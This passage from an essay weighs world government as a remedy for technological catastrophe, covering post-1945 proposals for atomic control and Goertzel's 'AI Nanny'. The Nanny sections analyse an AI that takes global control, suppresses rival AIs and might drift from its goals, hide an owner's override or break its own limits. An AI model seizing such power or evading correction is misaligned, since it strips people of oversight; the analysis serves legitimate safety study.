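On the left, *p* is the probability of devastation without the remedy, *r* is the share of that risk the remedy removes, and *D* is the harm devastation would do. On the right, *q* is how much the remedy adds to the probability of tyranny, *T* is the harm of that tyranny, and *C* is the remedy's ordinary harms, such as expense, lost privacy and wrongful arrests. If Bostrom is right about pre-emption, *q* could be very small or even negative. The Ye Wenjie effect would lower *r*, and officials who benefit from an emergency have an incentive to exaggerate *p*.

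All the numbers in this example are assumptions. The probability of devastation over the next century is 10 per cent, and the remedy removes 80 per cent of it. Devastation kills 15 per cent of 8.2 billion people, and each person killed loses 40 years of life, for a total of about 49 billion years. Tyranny lasts for a century and makes every year of life 30 per cent worse for everyone, which is equivalent to losing about 246 billion years. The remedy's ordinary burdens are equivalent to each person losing 0.1 per cent of every year, or about nine hours, for a century, which totals about 0.8 billion years.

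The remedy then averts an expected loss of 3.9 billion years, and 3.1 billion remain after subtracting its ordinary drawbacks. It is worth having only if it adds less than 1.3 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. This table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Changed assumption | Largest acceptable increase in the risk of tyranny |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 percentage points |
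| Devastation is twice as likely | 2.9 points |
| Tyranny makes life only 15% worse | 2.5 points |
| Ordinary costs are five times as high | None, because they exceed the benefit |
| Tyranny lasts 1,000 years | 0.13 points |
| Tyranny lasts a million years | 0.00013 points, or about one in 800,000 |

Under these assumptions, constant monitoring would not be worth having if it were as bad for each person as losing 44 hours a year, even with no risk of tyranny. The duration of the tyranny has by far the largest effect on how much risk of it is acceptable. Doubling the probability of devastation roughly doubles the acceptable risk, while making the tyranny last a million years instead of a century divides it by 10,000.

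On these assumptions, Caplan's figures would rule out a full world government. Raising the risk of tyranny from 0.1 to 25 per cent over a thousand years adds roughly 2.8 percentage points a century, more than 20 times the table's limit for a thousand-year tyranny. At that rate, the expected harm from tyranny would exceed the benefit even if devastation at Bostrom's threshold were otherwise certain and a world government completely prevented it. A narrower authority would presumably add less risk, but nobody has a good estimate of how much less.

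The result changes again if the catastrophe is human extinction. The philosopher Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity could last a million years, with an average population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, or 100 trillion lives in total. On those figures, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. If the tyranny also lasted a million years and made life 30 per cent worse, the remedy would be worth having as long as it added less than about 27 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Both harms would last equally long, so the duration cancels out and the comparison depends on how bad life under the tyranny would be. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the limit on the added risk would fall below 8 points.

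Cremer and Kemp warn that calculations like this can give a false sense of certainty and hide ethical judgements behind numbers. They are right that this example can't settle whether to build the remedy, since the answer ranges from 27 percentage points to about one in 800,000. But it still helps show which features of the remedy matter most. The acceptable risk would be about 4 percentage points if people could reliably dismantle a tyrannical authority within 30 years, compared with 0.13 points if the tyranny lasted a thousand years. A way out, such as an expiry date or a right to secede, could therefore be worth more than a modest improvement in the system's accuracy. However, a state could use the same way out to escape inspection and build the weapon.

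## World authorities limited to security, as proposed after 1945

People can also make a world authority less dangerous by restricting what it may do. After atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists, philosophers, lawyers and officials proposed several security-only world authorities, which would have power over war and weapons and little or no power over anything else. Some wanted a world government with its own army. The American government proposed a smaller agency that would control the world's uranium and run the plants that could turn it into explosives. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about that plan at the United Nations for six months in 1946 without reaching agreement.

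### Why its advocates kept it narrow

Proponents wanted a world authority limited to security mainly because governments might accept one. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion and elections, and neither would have let a world parliament decide these matters. But both had good reason to fear atomic war, and a country that gave up only the power to make war could keep its laws, taxes and economic system.

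In *Atomic War or Peace*, Albert Einstein (1947) thought a world authority could leave the ideological quarrel between East and West unsettled. He expected that their struggle would probably continue even if every Western country became socialist, as long as the countries on both sides stayed sovereign. The idea of a limited world authority also had support in the US Congress, where 111 members sponsored a resolution in 1949 to develop the United Nations into a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace" (quoted in *A History of Global Governance*, 2020).

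Caplan's worry that a global agency would outgrow its task also applies to a world authority limited to security. Economic crises and oppression can lead to war, so an authority charged with preventing war could claim power over them too. Advocates disagreed about where the authority's powers should end, and some changed their positions.

### Russell's single owner of the bomb

The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned the House of Lords on 28 November 1945 that the atomic bomb would soon become much cheaper and more destructive, according to Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament. He described how an atomic explosion might set off a far larger one by fusing hydrogen, which American scientists achieved seven years later. He concluded that making war rare would not be enough and that people would have to abolish it.

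Russell thought a treaty against the bomb was useless if nobody could enforce it, because a government that expects war loses more by obeying such a treaty than by breaking it. He also saw little hope in handing the bomb to the United Nations, which had no army capable of fighting a great power. He wanted a strong international body to have the only atomic weapons. Once that body existed, he expected political habits to develop that would keep it in place.

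Other peers tried to fit the idea into existing institutions. The Earl of Perth wanted the United Nations to use the bomb against any country that used it first. Since small countries would be giving up a weapon that could make them the equals of large ones, he thought the great powers should give up their veto in return. Viscount Maugham, a former Lord Chancellor, wanted "trustees for humanity" to hold the bombs, and thought the members of the Security Council could do this if they voted as a separate body without a veto. If they were unwilling, he would have left the bombs with the United States permanently, which would have put one dominant power in place of a world authority.

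Russell did not explain in the speech how anyone could make a great power submit, but he had thought about using force. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend that preventive war was the only way to save the world, though he would never advocate it, according to a chronology from the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. Within a few years he was arguing publicly that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Russell and Einstein disagreed in 1947 about the roles of the two superpowers and what to do immediately, according to David Blitz's *Non-Absolute Pacifism*. By the time the two men worked together again in 1955, both superpowers had tested hydrogen weapons, and threatening war would have been far more dangerous.

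Russell's later proposals still limited world authority to security. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he proposed a federation whose members would govern themselves in all matters unrelated to war and peace. Each unit of its armed forces would include several nationalities, so that no country's soldiers could easily break away and fight for their own government.

### Einstein's one further power

Einstein (1945) feared that atomic weapons would not keep the peace for long. In a letter of November 1945, he wrote that fear of their horrors deterred war but also drove countries towards preventive attacks. He blamed the great powers' sovereignty, which he thought made an arms race inevitable.

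Einstein set out his remedy that autumn in an article for *The Atlantic Monthly*, written with the broadcaster Raymond Swing. Time's *Einstein on Politics* called it ghost-written. *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of the article, proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union commit all their military strength to a world government. One person from each country would negotiate the constitution, and the Soviet Union would write the first draft because it was the only one of the three without the secret of the bomb. Smaller countries could then join or stay out.

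The world government Einstein proposed would control all military matters. Its only other power would be to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority and so created the kind of instability that leads to war. He gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He acknowledged that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but did not think conditions there threatened world peace.

That exemption was probably unavoidable if the Soviet Union was to join, but it shows how hard it would have been to apply the extra power fairly. Somebody would have had to decide which oppressive governments threatened peace, and the powerful ones would have been the most likely to avoid being labeled a threat. A broad enough reading could also have brought almost any political conflict under the authority's jurisdiction.

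By 1947 Einstein preferred to limit the authority to security alone, though he was unsure that this was possible, because economic upheavals could lead to war. Countries would keep only local police. The authority would mix soldiers from different countries and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments. Each country's voters would elect its delegates by secret ballot, a large demand to make of a dictatorship. No member could leave, and Einstein accepted that this risked civil war.

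The Soviet government had by then rejected the whole idea. Einstein wanted the other countries to go ahead anyway, while keeping no military secrets, letting Soviet observers attend every session and imposing no penalty for staying out. He hoped the Soviet Union would join once it saw that it could not prevent the new system. He admitted that he saw "great peril" in this course. Even with observers present, Soviet leaders would have had trouble telling the pooled armies of nearly every other country from an alliance against them.

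### Clark and Sohn's figures

The most detailed design for a world government limited to keeping the peace came from two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn. In *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, they rewrote the United Nations Charter article by article. Their version replaced the Security Council with an executive council whose members had no veto. The table gives the main figures from their revised plan.

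| Part of the plan | Figure |
|---|---|
| Disarmament | Two years of preparation, then cuts of 10% a year for ten years |
| National police after disarmament | At most 2 per 1,000 people, and never more than 500,000 |
| Standing world force | 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers |
| Reserve for that force | 600,000 to 1.2 million |
| Seats in the General Assembly | 30 for each of the four most populous countries, falling to 1 for the smallest |
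| Limit on United Nations revenue | 2% of gross world product |

Every country would reduce all its forces by the same percentage each year, while United Nations inspectors checked the results. The balance between rivals would therefore stay about the same. But cheating would become more valuable as disarmament went on. Twenty hidden bombs add only 2 per cent to an arsenal of 1,000, but they would make a country the world's only nuclear state once everyone else had disarmed. So Clark and Sohn wanted a separate United Nations agency to keep some nuclear weapons in reserve, which the world force could use only if somebody else had used nuclear weapons or was about to.

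The voting system was a compromise between allocating seats by population and giving every state the same number. The United States, with 30 seats and about 180 million people in 1960, would have had one seat for every 6 million people, China one for every 22 million, and Iceland one for about 176,000. According to the World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, delegates elected to the Assembly by the world's peoples would follow their own judgement when voting, not their governments' instructions. Courts could try individuals who broke the law, including heads of government, so the authority would not always have to punish a whole country.

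Clark and Sohn left nations and their peoples every power that the revised Charter did not grant to the United Nations, and added a bill of rights to protect individuals from it. Yet they also proposed a World Development Authority to reduce poverty, because they thought extreme inequality endangered peace. This went beyond security in the direction Einstein had thought might be necessary. Their revenue limit of two per cent of world output was also generous. Today it would be about $2.4 trillion a year, not far below what the world's governments spend on their armed forces.

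### Owning the dangerous plants

The American government's plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, was much narrower. It is named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state who chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the committee's board of five consultants. Most of the ideas came from one of those consultants, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

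The consultants first considered the most obvious proposal, banning atomic weapons while letting countries develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes under inspection. They unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military programmes have many steps in common, so inspectors would have to work out what a lawful plant's operators intended to do with the product. Small thefts would also be hard to notice. If a plant made 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured its output to within 1 per cent, 10 kilograms could disappear without showing up in the accounts, which is more than the 6 or so in the Nagasaki bomb.

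Inspection would also be hard to staff and widely resented. The consultants cited an estimate that checking one uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students, which the consultants thought Americans would find as obnoxious as anyone else would. Few good scientists would want the work, yet inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were watching, because they couldn't look for a process they had never heard of. Each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

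The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to carry out the dangerous activities itself. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run all the mines, refineries, separation plants and reactors that could supply material for bombs. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else discovered a new danger first. Countries and companies could still operate small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually run power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants wanted to leave them as many activities as safety allowed, partly to avoid centralizing too much power.

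Ownership would make cheating easier to recognize. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. A secret bomb programme would also need several large operations, any of which might reveal it. If it needed five, and the Authority had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one would be about 97 per cent.

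A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants expected the Authority to have at most a token guard, too weak to resist a national army. Instead, they wanted to distribute plants and stockpiles so that no country would gain an advantage by seizing those within its borders. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough bombs to influence a war. Other countries could use that time to prepare their defences or take over the plants on their own soil.

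One weakness was the consultants' hope of "denaturing" the fuel they leased out to make it unsuitable for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that this isn't technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. The power stations that the consultants considered safe would therefore have been more dangerous than they thought.

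The plan's larger weakness was that it provided warning but no protection if other governments failed to act. When Germany sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, the violation was obvious, but no other government stopped it. If countries did respond to a seizure by taking over the plants in their own territory, they would begin a nuclear arms race from a roughly equal start. That would still be better than a surprise attack, which was the danger the consultants most wanted to remove.

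### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet ban

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the Authority but added a system of punishment, which the consultants had deliberately left out.

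Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offences:

1. Possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally.
2. Possessing or separating material for one illegally.
3. Seizing the Authority's property or a plant that it had licensed.
4. Deliberately interfering with its work.
5. Running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Baruch proposed that the Security Council's permanent members should not be able to use their veto to protect an offender. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at the Nuremberg trials. He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

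The order of events mattered at least as much as the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that an early survey of Soviet uranium would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans gave up much. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through and lost little. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already assured American readers that the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, because the plants would still be on its soil.

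On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which would have banned atomic weapons themselves. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. The veto would remain. Gromyko later denied that the plan relied only on national punishment. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. He saw cooperation between nations as the only real guarantee.

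Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The veto dispute mattered less than it seemed to. A veto could have stopped the Security Council from authorizing punishment, but other countries could still have gone to war against the violator, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the only real sanction against a great power.

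Neither government had much hope for the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up on international control and kept talking for propaganda. Soviet leaders also wanted to embarrass the Americans and learn about their weapons. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

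At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that the Soviet abstention meant a veto in the Security Council. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate went on into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

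### Whether a community must come first

That year the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr published the best-known objection to these proposals, "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that people obey a government largely because they already belong to a community whose sense of justice its laws roughly express. Police can control a few people who refuse to obey, but they can't hold a deeply divided population together. Niebuhr therefore thought advocates were wrong to expect that nations could agree on a constitution, create a government and then grow together under it. The American states, for instance, had fought a war side by side before they adopted their constitution. He also doubted that fear of atomic war would unite the world, because peoples had often joined together against a common enemy but not out of fear of each other.

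In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American consultants had hoped that working together on the urgent problem of atomic energy would help create the missing community and lead to cooperation in other fields. Russell partly agreed with Niebuhr. He told the Lords that people would first have to create the will for international control, after which the machinery would be easy. Einstein moved in the same direction. In 1945 he had argued that a gradual approach to world government would help bring about war. In March 1950, in *Arms Can Bring No Security*, Einstein (1950) wrote that peaceful cooperation depends mainly on mutual trust and only secondarily on courts and police. He compared international control to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that millions of people ignored.

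Later European history partly supports both sides. In 1951 six countries that had recently been at war put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which eventually grew into the European Union. This suggests that a narrow institution can help create a community. But those countries also faced a common enemy and relied on American protection, which fits Niebuhr's view. His objection is weaker against an agency that runs uranium mines than against a world parliament, because an agency needs less loyalty from ordinary people. The objection becomes strong again when that agency has to punish a great power whose citizens think the punishment is unjust.

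### The fear of a permanent majority

Russell understood why the Soviet Union might refuse to be bound by votes. He told the Lords that the Russians expected to stand alone against everybody else in any conflict of interests, and they seemed to him to be right. Only about six of the United Nations' 51 founding members reliably voted with Moscow. Giving up the veto on atomic matters, as Baruch offered to do, was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for the United States than it would have been for the Soviet Union.

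Einstein tried to reduce this fear by suggesting that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the constitution. Clark and Sohn tried to reduce it with weighted voting, which would have given the Soviet Union and communist China as many seats each as the United States. The communist countries would still have been a clear minority.

The American majority did not last. Dozens of former colonies joined the United Nations, and by the 1970s the General Assembly often outvoted the United States. The United States cast its first Security Council veto in 1970. But Stalin could not have known this would happen, and being in the minority even temporarily might have been too dangerous for him if the majority could order an attack on his country.

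A narrow authority also threatened the Soviet system more than its advocates intended. Geologists and inspectors would have travelled through a country that depended on secrecy, and the elections Einstein proposed would have given Soviet citizens a secret ballot. Einstein conceded that Soviet leaders might be partly right to think their social structure could not survive under a world government. Denying the authority control over national laws and economies was therefore a better assurance for an open society than for a closed dictatorship.

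### A force strong enough to rule

An army that can stop a great power from going to war may also be able to rule it. Einstein admitted in 1945 that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He also thought that if countries did not create a world government by agreement, the winner of a future war would impose one in a much more dangerous form. That argument was reasonable in 1945, but it is weaker after more than 80 years without a third world war or a world government.

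Clark and Sohn tried to design the force so that it could not be used for a military takeover. Their plan would have limited each country's share of the troops to about 3 per cent, stationed the troops around the world, kept nuclear weapons out of their normal equipment and given the elected Assembly control of the budget. These rules would have made it hard for one country to capture the force, but would have done less to stop its commanders from seizing power.

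Much would have depended on the Assembly's control of the world force. Based on 1960 populations, Clark and Sohn's plan would have allowed the United States about 360,000 police and the Soviet Union about 430,000. The world force, with 600,000 people and heavy weapons, could probably have defeated either. Several large countries together could have raised more people, but after complete disarmament they would have had only light arms. If the force had disobeyed the Assembly, nobody else would have been ready to stop it.

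The Atomic Development Authority would have avoided this danger by having almost no force of its own. Its token guards would have been too weak to rule anyone or to stop a determined government from taking a plant. National armies would have had to prevent such a seizure, and they could also have resisted the Authority if it abused its position. Present-day advocates of a world state and of a looser union still disagree about whether a world authority should have its own forces or leave them with nations.

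### Why the plans won support and then failed

Zaidi and Dafoe stress how radical the American plan was. The United Nations Charter imposed no comparable obligations, and governments did not seriously discuss such strict control of any other weapon in the 1940s. Yet only about seven months after Hiroshima, the American government received a plan to put atomic plants under international ownership, and it then adopted a modified version as official policy.

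They give several reasons for this. Officials and the public believed that any future major war would destroy cities and kill millions. Many also expected atomic energy to provide cheap electricity and new medicines, which made a simple ban on the technology unattractive. A terrible war had just ended, and ordinary politics seemed to have failed. The United States was already helping to build new international institutions. Scientists who had worked on the bomb also formed effective campaign groups, and their new fame gave them access to newspapers and politicians.

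Some of the support for international control was shallow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had hoped that the bomb would strengthen his bargaining position with the Soviet Union, and he accepted a cooperative approach only after finding that it did not. Baruch may have changed the consultants' plan partly because he did not want to look like their messenger boy. Other supporters believed in international control. Oppenheimer defended the plan in *The New York Times Magazine* in June 1946 and agreed that permanent peace was impossible without world government, according to Common Dreams.

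Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments wanted very different agreements, had conflicting interests around the world and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. Secrecy and confused policymaking made matters worse. If this is right, a more tactful speech or a compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan.

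This history shows that a frightening new technology can quickly make drastic proposals respectable. It also gives reason to doubt that fear alone will get rivals to carry them out. But it is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing conclusions mainly from its outcome, since a single large shock might have changed that outcome. They also had much better evidence about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

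Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about governing AI and other powerful technologies, but they list several ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. Nuclear materials are easier to control without disrupting other industries. And additional nuclear weapons bring a state little advantage once it can reliably retaliate, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being worth having.

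## The AI Nanny

The planners of 1945 and 1946 hoped to keep a world authority within its limits through charters, votes and inspectors. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a guardian limited by its own programming. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. He imagined an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the whole world, stop dangerous technologies and eventually give up control. He said the idea irritated him, and he called his essay a "call to brains" because he wanted people to think about such a machine rather than start building one.

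### The problem Goertzel wanted to solve

Goertzel expected a "singularity", a runaway rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, and thought nobody could predict the outcome. He also expected technology to let people cause more and more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining terrorists who wanted to bring down civilization.

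None of the remedies other futurists had suggested satisfied Goertzel. Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel thought government regulators were too slow to enforce this. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted people to give up much more. Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build "Friendly AI", a vastly superhuman system that would keep its good intentions however often it rewrote itself. Goertzel thought nobody had any idea how to do that. He came "gradually and reluctantly" to favor a more modest machine that would protect people while they worked on the harder problem.

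He returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), his contribution to a symposium on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument for a singularity. Chalmers had argued that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than people, and then to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice, unless some "defeater" prevented it. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's reply to the symposium, divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are catastrophes and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or AI systems could build a more intelligent successor but lose interest or decide not to.

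Chalmers thought that if no singularity happened in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be motivational defeaters, meaning that people were disinclined to create one or actively prevented it. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible way this could happen. His 2012 paper is therefore partly a forecast, since frightened people might build a Nanny whether or not it was wise.

### The design

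Goertzel gave the Nanny these main features:

1. Mildly superhuman intelligence. It would be roughly as far above people as people are above apes.
2. Global surveillance. It would have access to powerful monitoring systems, both online and in the physical world. Unlike Bostrom's later Panopticon, it would not rely on human officers.
3. Control of robots. It would command a massive number of them, and would also have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings. It could therefore act without police or soldiers.
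4. Limits on changing itself. It would have a strong inhibition against altering its goals and against rapidly altering its own intelligence. Slow improvement would be allowed.
5. Goals that humans can reinterpret. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested that it was misreading its original goals.
6. Prevention of rival technologies. It would stop people from developing anything that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals.
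7. Handover. It would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and computers. This role goes far beyond that of the security-only authorities proposed after 1945. The duty to end scarcity would give it reason to run much of the world's economy.

The main protection for ordinary people is a strong inhibition against any action that a "strong majority" of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 per cent of the world's people would oppose. It could also mistreat a small minority if most people did not mind. Clark and Sohn added a bill of rights to their world government for similar reasons, but Goertzel's list has nothing like it. He called the list a simplified sketch,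 so a real design could include a bill of rights.

### A temporary or a permanent Nanny

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. In the 2012 paper he also considered a Nanny that would prevent a singularity forever. An entry on LessWrong, an internet forum with many members who study AI safety, divides temporary Nannies into those that give up control at a set time and those that do so once certain conditions are met.

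The permanent version is a full motivational defeater, because people would have decided never to build superintelligence. Its makers would not have to work out a safe handover, but any mistake in its goals would last as long as the Nanny did. The temporary version only delays the decision. Goertzel preferred it because he wanted a singularity and hoped that two centuries of protected research would show people which kind to choose.

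A fixed date is easy to check but may be wrong. Goertzel admitted that if researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. He considered the delay a minor drawback, since people would be living well in the meantime. A condition such as "when a safe successor exists" would avoid the wait, but somebody would have to judge whether the successor was safe, and a mistake could be fatal.

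Goertzel suggested restarting the Nanny if the 200 years ended without a solution, so a temporary guardian could last a very long time. With a 90 per cent chance of renewal at the end of each 200-year term, it would last 2,000 years on average.

### Five premises

Goertzel set out his argument as five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
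3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would very probably start a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He concluded that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. He called the first four premises likely but uncertain claims of fact, and the fifth a value judgement.

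The second premise is the trend for which Hanson had seen no data, though Goertzel's argument, like Bostrom's, could survive without it.

The third premise fits badly with one of Goertzel's replies. When critics said that worldwide surveillance was too hard to build, he answered that it was advancing very quickly and cited David Brin's prediction that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. If so, people might become better at monitoring technology. Goertzel could reply that nobody would have time to watch all the recordings, but that only supports using AI to interpret them, not giving one machine control of the world.

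There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. The fourth premise is that a Nanny is easier to make than a good singularity, but a task can be easier than an extremely hard one and still be too hard to do safely. Goertzel filled the gap informally by asking critics for a less odious alternative that was still realistic. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also disliked but thought people needed.

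### Whether a limited guardian is easier to make safe

Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. A system that keeps rewriting itself has to preserve its goals through changes its makers can't foresee, and they can't know how something vastly more intelligent than they are will behave. Goertzel thought the Nanny would avoid these problems because it would change slowly and stay fairly close to human intelligence. He expected that a concerted effort could produce one in a couple of decades.

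Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Writers on LessWrong call such a system "FAI-complete", meaning that making it safe requires the ability to make Friendly AI. They apply the same label to an AI that only answers questions, because a truthful answer about what to do depends on good judgement about what matters.

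Forum members had made similar criticisms when Althaus (2011) shared Goertzel's essay in *LINK*. One member, jimrandomh, argued that limiting the Nanny's intelligence would remove little of the danger if it still controlled the world. Even if it never changed itself, its goals could drift as the world changed and the words in them came to cover different things. Whether people oppose an action also depends heavily on how it is presented. A plan that almost everyone would reject might consist of steps that each look harmless, and people who had come to trust the Nanny might not object to anything. Vladimir Nesov thought a Nanny would be even harder to build than Friendly AI, because it would have to be just as safe and also do one specific job.

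The duty to accept correction is meant to deal with such mistakes, but jimrandomh called it a security hole, because people can also persuade a machine to replace a correct interpretation with a wrong one. Goertzel compared the Nanny spotting a dangerous project to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This comparison suggests another difficulty, since people in the chimpanzees' position are unlikely to notice when their supervisor has misunderstood its instructions. A larger gap in intelligence would help the Nanny control people but make it harder for them to correct it.

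Goertzel admitted that there was no perfect solution and that the Nanny might even misread its duty to keep an open mind. He advised people to learn how it behaved before giving it much power, and maintained that it should be judged against the alternatives.

Goertzel and his critics could both be partly right. Suppose that Friendly AI requires solutions to five independent problems, and that a Nanny requires only four of them. If each problem has a 50 per cent chance of being solved in time, the chance of success is about 3 per cent for Friendly AI and 6 per cent for the Nanny. But if the fifth problem, keeping goals stable through rapid self-improvement, has only a 5 per cent chance, Friendly AI's chance falls to 0.3 per cent and the Nanny becomes 20 times as likely to succeed. The Nanny would then be much easier, as Goertzel claims, but it would still require solving most of the same problems,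 as Muehlhauser and Salamon argue, and would have a 94 per cent chance of failure.

Goertzel also assumed that the AI would be a system like his own OpenCog, in which programmers write the goals explicitly. He conceded that giving a machine a Nanny's goals might be a more serious problem if its designers only weakly understood how it represented the world, as with a close copy of the human brain. So far, AI has developed in the direction he thought less suitable for a Nanny. Today's leading models are not copies of brains, but they too get their behaviour largely from training, and their developers understand only part of what happens inside them.

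### Staying ahead of rivals

Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but raised a different worry, that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time anyone finished one, somebody else would probably have an ordinary AI at the next level of intelligence, and the Nanny would be obsolete.

A large enough project might avoid this. Suppose that a Nanny takes 50 per cent more work than an ordinary AI, and that doubling a project's resources makes it only 1.4 times as fast. The Nanny project would then need 2.25 times the resources of its strongest rival to finish at the same time. Chalmers imagined a worldwide Manhattan Project with far more resources than any other, but he doubted that governments could coordinate so well. A single breakaway project could also lead to a worse result than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. Nesov thought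 the proposal was vague enough for many AGI projects to adopt as a cover without changing what they did, which would make this outcome more likely.

Goertzel's answers mostly concern what happens after the Nanny is running, when it could find rival projects early and stop them. It would have to keep doing this for a long time. If the chance of a rival escaping it were 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one escape in 200 years would be about 18 per cent. Keeping that below 1 per cent would require a yearly chance of no more than about one in 20,000.

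The limits on the Nanny's self-improvement would matter most if a rival AI escaped suppression. A rival without such limits could improve faster, so the Nanny would have to break its own rule or risk losing control. Another of Goertzel's replies has the same weakness. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any kind of AI system would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applied to systems competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none, but this holds only while the Nanny suppresses every rival.

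### Who would build it

Critics told Goertzel that a Nanny would require a world government, and he replied, "OK, yes it would … sort of." Either one party would build it and impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the risks.

Goertzel was less convincing about the risk that the builders might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He thought they might hold back because others who suspected a secret password would probably capture and torture them to get it. But that danger gives builders a reason to hide an override well, and people might suspect honest builders too. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is better because it would let many people inspect the design, although it would also help rivals copy the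 parts that made the machine intelligent.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, object that the Nanny does not solve the main problem of how the first AI would gain power over the whole world. It could take over by force, or most countries could join peacefully and then compel the remaining "rogue states". They think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions, though countries might give up their sovereignty after a computer virus wrecked infrastructure or a self-improving AI failed spectacularly. They also warn that a country planning to use its AI to stop everyone else's could provoke a nuclear attack before the AI was ready. Craig sees much the same danger in creating a world state.

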